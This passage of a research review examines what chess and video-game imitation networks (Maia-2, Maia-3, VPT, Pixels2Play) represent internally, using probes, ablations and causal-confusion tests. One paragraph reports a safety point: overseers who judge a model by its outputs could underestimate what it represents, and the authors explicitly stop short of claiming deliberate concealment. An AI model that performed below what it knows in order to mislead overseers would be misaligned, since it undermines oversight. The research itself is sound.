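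Jiao and colleagues conclude that Maia-2 mainly retains information about these concepts at low ratings but uses it differently. They do not claim this is the only way the rating affects its moves.

The choice of positions weakens the evidence from the new output layers. A position qualified for a concept only if the best move responded to that concept and the low-rating move did not. Suppose the concept is that a black piece on e5 has too few defenders. Capturing on e5 counts as a response, so the training examples would contain many positions where that capture is best. The new layer could learn to favor captures on e5 in general. That would help in test positions chosen the same way and hurt in positions chosen for other concepts, which is the pattern Jiao and colleagues found. At least 27 of the 71 concepts concern a single square, so this could affect many of the results. A stricter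 test would include positions where the piece on e5 has too few defenders but the best move is somewhere else.

The original network's score of 14.4 percent may also exaggerate the gap, because it counts only the network's top move. In the mate puzzle, Maia-2 preferred another move at 1100 but gave the mate a probability of 0.22. If the best move is often a close second at low ratings, a small change to the output layer would be enough to put it first. Jiao and colleagues could check this by reporting the probability the original network gives the best move.

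Amplifying features has a similar limitation. Jiao and colleagues changed Maia-2's activations after its last attention step, where little remains except averaging, rescaling and the output layer, so the amplified features act almost directly on the move scores. By contrast, when Karvonen deleted a piece from the middle layers of a chess network, later layers could still compute new moves from the changed board. The Maia-2 experiment shows that the features push the network towards good moves, but not that the network normally computes a reply from a threat.

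None of these objections affects the probe results. Probes could read the threats from the activations at low ratings, whatever the new output layers learned. Jiao and colleagues say this matters for AI safety because an overseer who judges a model by its performance could underestimate the information it represents internally. They add that their experiments don't show that language models work the same way, or that a weak answer indicates deliberate concealment.

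### How much follows from Maia-2's design?

Maia-2's architecture gives a reason, which Jiao and colleagues do not discuss, to expect stable concepts across ratings whether or not weak players notice threats. The encoder processes the board before the ratings enter, so its output for a given position is the same for a beginner and an expert. That output has to include whatever the network needs to predict the strongest players. The transformer layers only add to the encoder's vectors, so a probe after those layers may be detecting a threat that the encoder computed without using the rating.

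The training objective supports the same conclusion. Maia-2 learned to predict the human move and also to list all the legal moves in a position, at every rating. That list includes the legal captures, which are the subject of 18 of the 172 concepts. For these concepts, training directly discouraged the network from losing the information at low ratings. Many of the attack concepts are closely related to these 18.

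A more general reason is that Maia-2 predicts what a group of players will do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 percent of players rated 1100 notice the threat to f7 and defend against it, while 60 percent play 3...Nf6. The network does best if it predicts both moves in those proportions. Hardly anyone would make the defensive move in a similar position without the threat, so the network has to detect the threat to predict well in both positions, even though individual players can miss it completely.

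The design does not guarantee stable concepts. The transformer layers could have made threats harder to decode, as they did with Stockfish's evaluation at low ratings. Fitting the same 172 probes to the encoder's output would show how much of the 96 percent accuracy was present before the model used the ratings. Tang and colleagues trained a version of Maia-2 without the legal-move and other extra labels. It predicted human moves only slightly less well than a version trained on the same games with the labels (52.1 compared with 52.7 percent), so probing it would be a practical way to test the labels' influence.

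The concepts are also limited, because each label depends only on the current position. Jiao and colleagues left out plans and judgments that depend on several moves. The label for f7 is the same whether White threatens mate or only a pawn. A network could represent at every rating that f7 has too few defenders, but represent the mate threat only at high ratings. This would fit both the stable probes for attacks and the changing probes for evaluation.

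### Do weak players miss threats or misjudge them?

Black may have played 3...Nf6 without noticing that the queen and the bishop both attack f7. Or Black may have noticed but assumed that the king could take the queen, or may have thought that White would have to save the queen first. At a low rating, Maia-2 resembles a player who notices the attackers but draws the wrong conclusion. Whether weak players share this error depends on which of these mistakes they make.

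Studies of eye movements suggest that weaker players take longer to notice what matters. In *It Takes Two*, a study of how players recognise pieces, novices needed to look at both pieces involved in a check to be sure of it. *Expert vs. novice differences in the detection of relevant information* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2014) describes an experiment by Bilalić and colleagues in which players counted the black pieces attacking white ones. Experts looked more at the pieces involved in threats, and the difference appeared within three seconds.

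Sheridan and Reingold's own experiment used pairs of positions that differed by one piece, a bishop in one and a knight in the other. Swapping the piece put the best move in a different part of the board. They gave eight such problems to 17 experts and 24 novices, with up to three minutes for each. Experts found the best move 93 percent of the time and novices 52 percent. On their first look at a region, experts averaged 2.2 fixations if it was relevant and 1.4 if it was not, while novices averaged about two in either case. Over the whole problem, both groups spent more time looking at the relevant region.

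So novices eventually look at the right part of the board, at least when they go on to find the best move. Sheridan and Reingold analysed eye movements only for problems that the players solved, so that they could compare experts and novices who had done equally well. Their results therefore cannot show where novices looked before they made a mistake, which we would need to know to compare them with Maia-2's blunders.

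Weak players can also recognise a bad move once they have considered it. In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, experts and novices were given problems in which a familiar-looking move was a blunder. Both groups gradually looked away from the squares involved, and most novices chose a different move.

These experiments suggest that some blunders happen because a player never examines the relevant pieces, especially when time is short. Others must come from misjudging a threat the player has seen, but no study gives the proportions. Researchers could measure these proportions by stopping players just after a blunder and asking which pieces had been under attack. Maia-2 would fail the standard of shared error if most of these players could not name the threat, but its mistakes might be more human than they look if most could.

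### A network that uses the rating from the start

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, a successor to Maia-2 that avoids the problem of the shared encoder. Maia-3 is a transformer with a separate vector for each of the 64 squares. It attaches both players' ratings to every square at the input, so no part of the network processes the board without them. On the same test positions, the largest version of Maia-3 predicted 57.1 percent of human moves, compared with 52.0 percent for Maia-2.

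Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied a medium-sized version with eight layers and 16 attention heads in each. The experiment concerned forks in which one piece attacks the king and queen at once. Litman removed the output of one head at a time and measured how much the score for the forking move changed. The average layer of these effects is

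D = Σ l·m(l) / Σ m(l)

where l is the number of the layer, from 0 to 7, and m(l) is the total size of the changes from removing each of its heads. A higher D means that the move depends more on late layers.

Litman repeated this at ratings from 700 to 2500, using positions where the fork was the network's top move at every rating. D rose at each of the 18 steps, by a total of 0.88 layers for knight forks and 0.52 to 0.55 for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. For knight forks, a head in the third layer contributed about the same amount at all ratings, but two heads in later layers became four to eight times more influential as the rating rose. One of these heads appears to link a valuable piece to the squares from which a knight could fork it.

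D also rose for quiet moves, and by 0.21 to 0.32 layers for blunders, even though the blunders became less likely as the rating increased. But D rose much more for knight forks than for the best other move in the same positions.

Litman notes the parallel with people, who plan further ahead as they become more expert. The parallel is loose, because a network's layers don't correspond to successive moves in a game. If the shift reflected deeper planning, we would expect it to be larger for longer mates. Measured against the best other move, it was 0.15 layers for mate in one, 0.10 for mate in two and 0.12 for mate in three, with overlapping margins of error.

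The results fit Jiao and colleagues' account but do not confirm it. Removing a head shows how much the head affects a move but does not show what information the model contains. At a low rating, Maia-3 might detect a fork and give it little weight, or it might not fully compute the fork. Probing Maia-3 for forks at each rating would help distinguish these possibilities, and the results would be easier to interpret because Maia-3 has no rating-free encoder.

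Such a test should include very low ratings. About half or more of Litman's shift occurred between 700 and 1100, and Maia-2 puts everyone below 1100 in one category, so Jiao and colleagues may have had little chance to see how the network represents real beginners. The two networks learned from games played at different speeds, which Lichess rates separately, so the ratings are not exactly comparable.

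### Estimating strength from the moves alone

Both Maia networks receive the players' strength as an input. Karvonen found that a network can also estimate strength from the moves. A linear probe used the 16-layer chess network's activations from turns 25 to 35 to classify White as rated below 1550 or above 2050. It was right 90.5 percent of the time, compared with 69.3 percent for a probe on an untrained network. The network was given no ratings, but a player's strength helps to predict the next move.

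Karvonen then averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players, did the same for 2,000 games by weak players, and subtracted the weak players' average from the strong players'. Karvonen added the resulting skill vector to the network's activations, or subtracted it from them, while the network played against the lowest level of Stockfish. The table shows the percentage of points that the network won, with a draw counting as half a point.

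| Start of the game | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The network played badly after random openings, but adding the skill vector multiplied its score by 2.6. Karvonen suggests that the network inferred from the random moves that the players were weak, and predicted weak play to match. The probe's results support this explanation, since it classified 99.4 percent of 4,000 games with random openings as low-skill. Part of the network's poor play therefore came from imitating weak players.

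Subtracting the vector made the network lose most of its games, although more than 98 percent of its moves remained legal. Karvonen chose the strength of the change with legality in mind, so the high rate is expected, but it shows that a network can play much worse while still tracking the board well enough to make mostly legal moves. Karvonen did not probe the board or any threats after subtracting the vector. Doing so would test Jiao and colleagues' conclusion in a network that has to infer both the position and the players' strength.

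## What has been found inside agents trained on gameplay video?

Some networks learn to play by imitating video of people playing, taking in a stream of images and producing key presses and mouse movements. Researchers know far less about what these networks represent than about what board-game networks represent. There seem to be no published probes of the main ones for the things a player keeps track of, such as inventory, position, objects out of view or the current subgoal. The most detailed study used methods other than probing to examine a Minecraft agent, which had also learned from rewards.

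### How VPT learned Minecraft

In the game Minecraft, players explore a world made of blocks, gather materials and turn them into tools. People have posted a huge amount of Minecraft video online, but the videos don't record which keys the players pressed, so a network cannot learn from them directly the way a chess network learns from lists of moves.

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, solved this by training one network to label the videos for another. They paid people to play while software recorded their keys and mouse, and used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers the player's action at each moment from the frames before and after it. On recordings it had not seen, this network got 90.6 percent of key presses right and accounted for 97 percent of the variation in mouse movements. It then labelled about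 70,000 hours of web video with inferred actions. Finally, the researchers trained a policy (a network that chooses actions) to imitate those labels by minimising

Σ −log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

where oₜ is the frame at time t, aₜ is the inferred action, and π is the probability that the policy gave to that action. This is the same loss as for a chess network, with frames in place of earlier moves.

The labelling network's task is easier because it also sees later frames. If the view rises in the next few frames, the player has probably just jumped. The policy has to predict the jump before it happens, and whether the player jumps depends on what they are trying to do. When Baker and colleagues trained both kinds of network on the same recordings, the labelling network needed about a hundredth as much data as the policy.

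The resulting policy chopped down trees, made planks, swam and hunted animals, but it imitated good players poorly. It averaged 0.19 crafting tables, which players need for most tools, per hour of play, while the paid players averaged 5.44. Training it further to imitate people building a simple house raised its rate 213-fold, and it began to make stone tools.

Baker and colleagues also trained a smaller version with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. It eventually made the pickaxe in 2.5 percent of ten-minute games, compared with 12 percent for people with the same goal. VPT therefore refers both to models trained only by imitation and to agents that were then trained with rewards.

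Baker and colleagues suggested that a network trained to predict what people will do next would contain the most important information in a scene and might be useful for describing videos. They left that idea for future work, and probes would be a direct way to test it.

### A world that is mostly out of sight

A list of chess moves determines the whole board, so a perfect probe is possible in principle. Minecraft video shows only part of the world, so a network's activations can't contain what lies underground or behind an unexplored hill. Researchers therefore need to limit their labels to facts the video has already revealed, such as the location of a chest the player walked past.

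Probing experiments also have to distinguish memory from information in the current image. The bar at the bottom of the screen shows some of the items a player carries, so a probe for those items might only be reading the current image. A probe for items stored elsewhere in the inventory, or for a chest that is now behind the player, would test whether the network retains information from earlier frames.

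Labels are also harder to obtain than in chess. The running game holds an exact record of every block and creature, but web videos don't include it. Even with that record, a researcher would have to pick a few facts from a vast number, most of them unimportant, whereas a chess researcher can label all 64 squares.

An experiment on a card game suggests that the gap between visible and hidden facts can be large. *SkyNet* (2026) fitted linear probes to a planning agent's activations at 44,179 decisions. The probes explained 75 to 85 percent of the variation in the number of face-down cards and 71 to 77 percent of the variation in deck size, both of which the agent could observe. They recovered no usable hidden information from the basic agent, and only a modest amount from versions trained with additional prediction tasks. Averaging probe results over all the facts in a game could hide this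 difference.

### Six seconds of memory

*Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) studied a version of VPT with 250 million weights. The model first learned to imitate people, then played for more than 230,000 hours of game time with rewards for progress towards a diamond pickaxe. The results therefore reflect both kinds of training and cannot show which one produced a given behaviour.

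This agent can attend to only the latest 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds of play, yet it takes three to ten minutes to make a diamond pickaxe. Jucys and colleagues wanted to know how it keeps track of where it is in a task that long. They compared the agent to Clive Wearing, a musician with severe amnesia who could remember only about seven seconds but could still play long piano pieces.

Jucys and colleagues first plotted how strongly each of the agent's 64 attention heads attended to each earlier frame. The agent always attended to the last three or four frames and kept attending to a few older ones for as long as they remained within the 128-frame window. These older frames included one in which a block of stone had just broken and one with the message that appears after a player makes a stone pickaxe. They suggest that the recent frames describe what is happening now and the older ones mark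 the current stage of the task, but they call this speculative.

Their other experiments show that memory affects what the agent does:

| Change to the agent or its input | Result |
|---|---|
| Erase the memory before every frame | It barely managed to chop one log and crafted nothing |
| Replace 128 frames with plain red | The probability of attacking a tree recovered within a few frames; choices about where to look took much longer |
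| Insert one frame of the inventory screen | One head focused on it for as long as it could; small effects, of about 0.1 percent, lasted beyond 128 frames |
| Repeat the first frame 1,000 times | One head still attended to every fourth frame |

The agent may need to remember less than its striking failure without memory suggests. During training, its memory was empty only at the start of a game. Erasing it before every frame puts the agent in a situation it has never encountered, which may cause some of the failure.

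The repeated frame shows that attention plots can mislead, because a head that attends to every fourth copy of the same image cannot be selecting frames for their content. More generally, an attention weight shows which frame a head draws on, but not what information it takes. The head that keeps attending to the broken stone might pass on the agent's stage in the task, its depth underground or only the colour of the block. A probe could distinguish these possibilities by testing whether each can be predicted from the activations.

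Jucys and colleagues also set the outputs of the attention heads to zero, one at a time, for every frame of a 15-second recording. With 128 outputs for each of 64 heads, this meant 8,192 changes per frame. The changes affected the probability of attacking only when the agent was uncertain, not when that probability was already close to 0 or 100 percent. An intervention that has no effect when the probability is near either extreme is therefore little evidence that the information it removed was irrelevant.

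### The villager under the leaves

The study's best-known result is that the agent sometimes attacked computer-controlled villagers in brown clothes when they stood under tree leaves. The villagers usually ran away, and the agent stopped attacking. Jucys and colleagues then used invisible blocks to hold a villager in place under leaves and logs. In roughly 30 percent of these games, the agent punched the villager to death, which takes about 20 punches.

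They conclude that the agent mistook the villager for a tree trunk. This is plausible, since the agent normally begins a game by chopping the nearest tree, and in one recorded game it punched the villager for about three seconds and then looked up to chop the logs. But the agent might instead represent the figure as a villager and attack anyway, because it has learned to attack whatever stands beneath leaves. Maia-2 posed a similar problem, since its predicted moves did not address threats that probes could still find in its activations. For this agent, researchers could train a probe to distinguish villagers from trunks in ordinary scenes, then apply it to the villager under the leaves.

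A human player would hardly make this mistake after a close look. The agent may have made it partly because its later training rewarded it for collecting logs, which may have strengthened a habit of attacking anything that looked like a tree. The mistake is therefore not reliable evidence that imitation gives a network a very different picture of the game. Baker and colleagues released the weights of their models, so researchers could repeat the test on the version that learned only by imitation.

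Chance also plays a large part in what the agent does. In about 100 games with one villager on each side, it went left and right about equally often, occasionally ran past both villagers, and once turned around and walked away. In an earlier trial, the agent had enough logs for a crafting table but dropped them and went to look for trees. Jucys and colleagues needed more than 500 further games to see this again. They also studied only one trained network, and note that another trained from a different random starting point might not attack the villager.

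### Newer agents, and probes of related networks

Later agents learned from many more games. In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. They chose videos in which players displayed a picture of their controller on screen, and read the actions from that picture. They report no probes, but NitroGen chooses its next 16 actions from a single frame, so it cannot remember anything that has left the screen. Magne and colleagues found no benefit from adding past frames, probably because the current image is enough to choose an action in most of these games. If so, training a network to imitate people in fast action games is unlikely to produce the kind of memory a player has.

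WHAM, a Microsoft model, learned from human play of *Bleeding Edge*, an online combat game. According to *Towards Data-Efficient, Real-Time World Models* (2026), it predicts both the next video frame and the player's next controller action, and it can generate long, consistent sequences of play. That makes it a promising subject for probes, because a model must keep some record of an off-screen object to draw it correctly when it returns.

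But realistic video is weak evidence of such a record. *StatePlay* (2026) found that current game world models generate plausible scenes but still struggle to follow the rules of the game, and that the open-source ones neither explicitly model nor predict the game's internal state. These findings concern the models' design and output. A network can represent a state it wasn't trained to predict, as the Othello networks did, so only examining the activations would show whether these models keep such a record.

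Probes have worked on related networks. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) examined two models that had learned to simulate the Atari games *Breakout* and *Pong*. Linear probes recovered the positions of objects and the score, and shifting the activations along the probes' directions changed the models' predictions accordingly. However, these models came from reinforcement learning rather than imitation of people, and both games display the objects and the score on the screen. *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025) probed a model that controls a robot. Probes on the model's activations predicted changes in the state of the scene better than the baselines did.

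The most relevant precedent concerns subgoals. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) trained a six-layer transformer on records of goal-directed behaviour in a simple grid world. The records did not label subgoals, but linear probes could decode the current subgoal from activations deep in the network. A Minecraft policy could likewise learn to represent that a player is looking for iron, since this would help to predict the next few minutes of play. Whether VPT does so is an open question.

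### Copying the wrong cue

A model trained to imitate people can learn to predict their actions from something that accompanies those actions but doesn't cause them, which researchers call causal confusion. In the standard example, a network learns to drive from video taken inside a car that shows a brake light on the dashboard. The light is on whenever the driver brakes, so the network may learn to brake when the light is on. It then predicts the driver's recorded actions very well, but on the road it fails to brake for an obstacle, because the light comes on only after the car brakes.

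In games, the easiest cue to rely on is the previous action, because players hold keys down for many frames. According to Baker and colleagues, collecting one log in Minecraft takes 60 consecutive attack actions. A program that always repeated the previous action would predict 59 of these 60 correctly but would never start chopping.

*Pixels to Play* (Yue, Green and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in Pixels2Play, a network that learned several 3D games partly from video with inferred actions. The network scored well on recorded play but played poorly until the researchers hid its past actions from it. Hiding them also removed information the network sometimes needed. In a racing game, for example, players can shift into gear at any point during the countdown, and a model that doesn't know whether it has already shifted cannot learn to become more likely to shift as time runs out.

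VPT never received its past actions as input, but they can be visible in the video frames it sees. Jucys and colleagues noticed that one attention head's output followed the four-frame cycle of the agent's swinging arm. The agent's attention to the last few frames might therefore help it continue what it was doing, as well as see what is happening in the game.

For the 2026 version of Pixels2Play, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, restored the past actions and trained on more than 8,300 hours of human play. They first studied causal confusion in a toy version of the driving example. Small networks received two useful bits of input (whether there was an obstacle and whether the brake light was on) and three random numbers. The researchers measured

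c = log p(brake | obstacle, light off) − log p(brake | no obstacle, light on)

If a network braked with probability 0.9 for the obstacle alone and 0.3 for the light alone, c would be log 3, or about 1.1 with natural logarithms. A network that relied mainly on the light would have a negative c. Deeper networks learned to rely on the obstacle faster. A network without a nonlinear layer made no progress, even though a weighted sum is enough to express the correct rule.

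In real games, nobody can list all the misleading cues, so Yue and colleagues tested how much the full-size models relied on images. They replaced some frames with frames from other scenes in the same game, left the past actions unchanged, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities of each action given the original and altered frames. It is zero if the images make no difference. The divergence generally rose with model size, up to 1.2 billion weights, and with the amount of data, except when there was very little data.

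This is good evidence that larger models copy their past actions less, but it does not establish that they use the right part of the image. The brake light in the driving example is also part of the image, so a network that relied on it would score highly. Because the test measures outputs, models that represent the game internally in many different ways could all score highly.

In one maze in the game *Quake*, the player has to press three red buttons to open a door. The models consistently failed to press all three, but succeeded much more often when given the written instruction "press the red button". Yue and colleagues explain that skipping a button changes the sequence of actions only slightly, so imitation gives the model little incentive to learn to press them all. For a player, the number of buttons left is probably one of the most important things to remember. A probe for that number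 could show whether the model fails to track it or tracks it without acting on it.

### Training on where people look

If an imitator relies on the wrong part of the image, a record of where the player was looking might correct it. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded the eye movements of people playing 15 Atari games for a total of 1,160 minutes. They turned the gaze points around each moment into a map g that is bright where the player looked. Then they trained a network to minimise

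L = L(imitation) + λ · L(gaze)

where L(gaze) is the average squared difference between g and a map of where the network's last image-processing layer is most active, and λ sets how much the gaze counts. The network needs no gaze data once it starts to play.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues also made a misleading version of each game that displayed the previous action on the screen. The table shows the average scores for four of the games and the average change across all 15.

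| Game | Normal, imitation only | Normal, with gaze | Misleading cue, imitation only | Misleading cue, with gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demon Attack | 734 | 1,123 | 263 | 437 |
| Seaquest | 506 | 675 | 406 | 568 |
| Breakout | 6.8 | 8.2 | 5.0 | 7.9 |
| Road Runner | 13,118 | 12,759 | 9,177 | 9,166 |
| Average change, 15 games | | +13.0% | | +27.1% |

The abstract's much larger figure of 179 percent compares this improvement with the improvements from other methods, not with the scores of plain imitation.

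Training with gaze helped about twice as much when there was a misleading cue, which suggests that it reduces causal confusion. It did not eliminate the confusion, because in 11 of the 15 games the gaze-trained network with the misleading cue still scored lower than plain imitation without the cue. Banayeeanzade and colleagues add that their method is not designed for confusion over time, such as copying actions from earlier frames. Magne and colleagues dealt with the on-screen cue more simply, by covering the picture of the controller in their training videos.

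The method trains a network's activity to resemble human gaze, so the resemblance is not evidence that imitation alone would produce it. Gaze also covers only what is on the screen. A player can remember a chest behind them without looking at it, and training on gaze would not teach the network to remember the chest.

### A probe for something the player can no longer see

A Minecraft experiment comparable to the board-game studies could test whether a crafting table's location can be decoded from VPT's activations after the table leaves the screen. A crafting table suits this test because players often have to return to it and the game can supply its exact location.

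The model should be the version of VPT trained only by imitation, and its input should be new recordings of people playing while the game logs its full state, so that the model and the player see the same frames. The model's own games would provide few examples. At the rates Baker and colleagues measured, people would make about 1,100 crafting tables in 200 hours of play, but the model would make only about 40.

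The label would be the direction of the table relative to the player's view, divided into eight sectors of 45 degrees. Suppose the table is ahead and to the right, just outside the picture. If the player turns 90 degrees to the left, the table stays out of view and is now behind them and to the right. Since no frame after the turn shows this, the network can get the direction right only by combining information from earlier frames with the turn, much as an Othello network has to compute which discs have flipped.

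Researchers would fit a linear probe to each layer and test it on worlds not used in the fitting. A random split of frames would put nearly identical neighbouring frames in both the training and test sets. As baselines, they would run the same probe on an untrained network and on VPT with its memory erased before each frame. Only accuracy above both baselines would count as learned memory. They should also plot accuracy against the time since the table was last visible. If accuracy falls to the baseline after about 6.4 seconds, the network's memory of the table probably ends with its attention window.

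For the intervention, researchers could adapt the method in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). That study fitted linear probes to a network that plays a box-pushing puzzle, changed the activations until a probe's score reached a chosen level, and counted how often the network's action changed to match. In Minecraft, researchers could add the direction for "table on the left" just after the player has gathered enough stone for a pickaxe, and check whether the policy becomes more likely to turn left. They should do this when the policy gives no camera movement a high probability, since Jucys and colleagues found that small changes have no effect on actions the agent already gives a high probability. Adding a random vector of the same size would serve as a control.

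The human measure would come from the same recordings. The game would pause at unpredictable moments, the screen would go blank, and the player would point to where they think the table is. The answers would use the same eight sectors as the probe, so researchers could check whether the player and the probe are wrong at the same moments and in the same direction. If each were wrong 20 percent of the time, independently, both would be wrong 4 percent of the time. A higher figure might only mean that both make more errors after a long delay or several turns, so researchers would have to compare moments of similar difficulty.

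Players who expect the game to be paused for the question may start to memorise the table's location. Asking about several things, and only a few times per hour, would reduce this. Brain recordings would avoid the interruption, but they would be less direct than asking the player to point to the table. *Reason to Play* (2026) used brain recordings to compare people learning new games with language models trained to reason, but not with agents that imitate human play.
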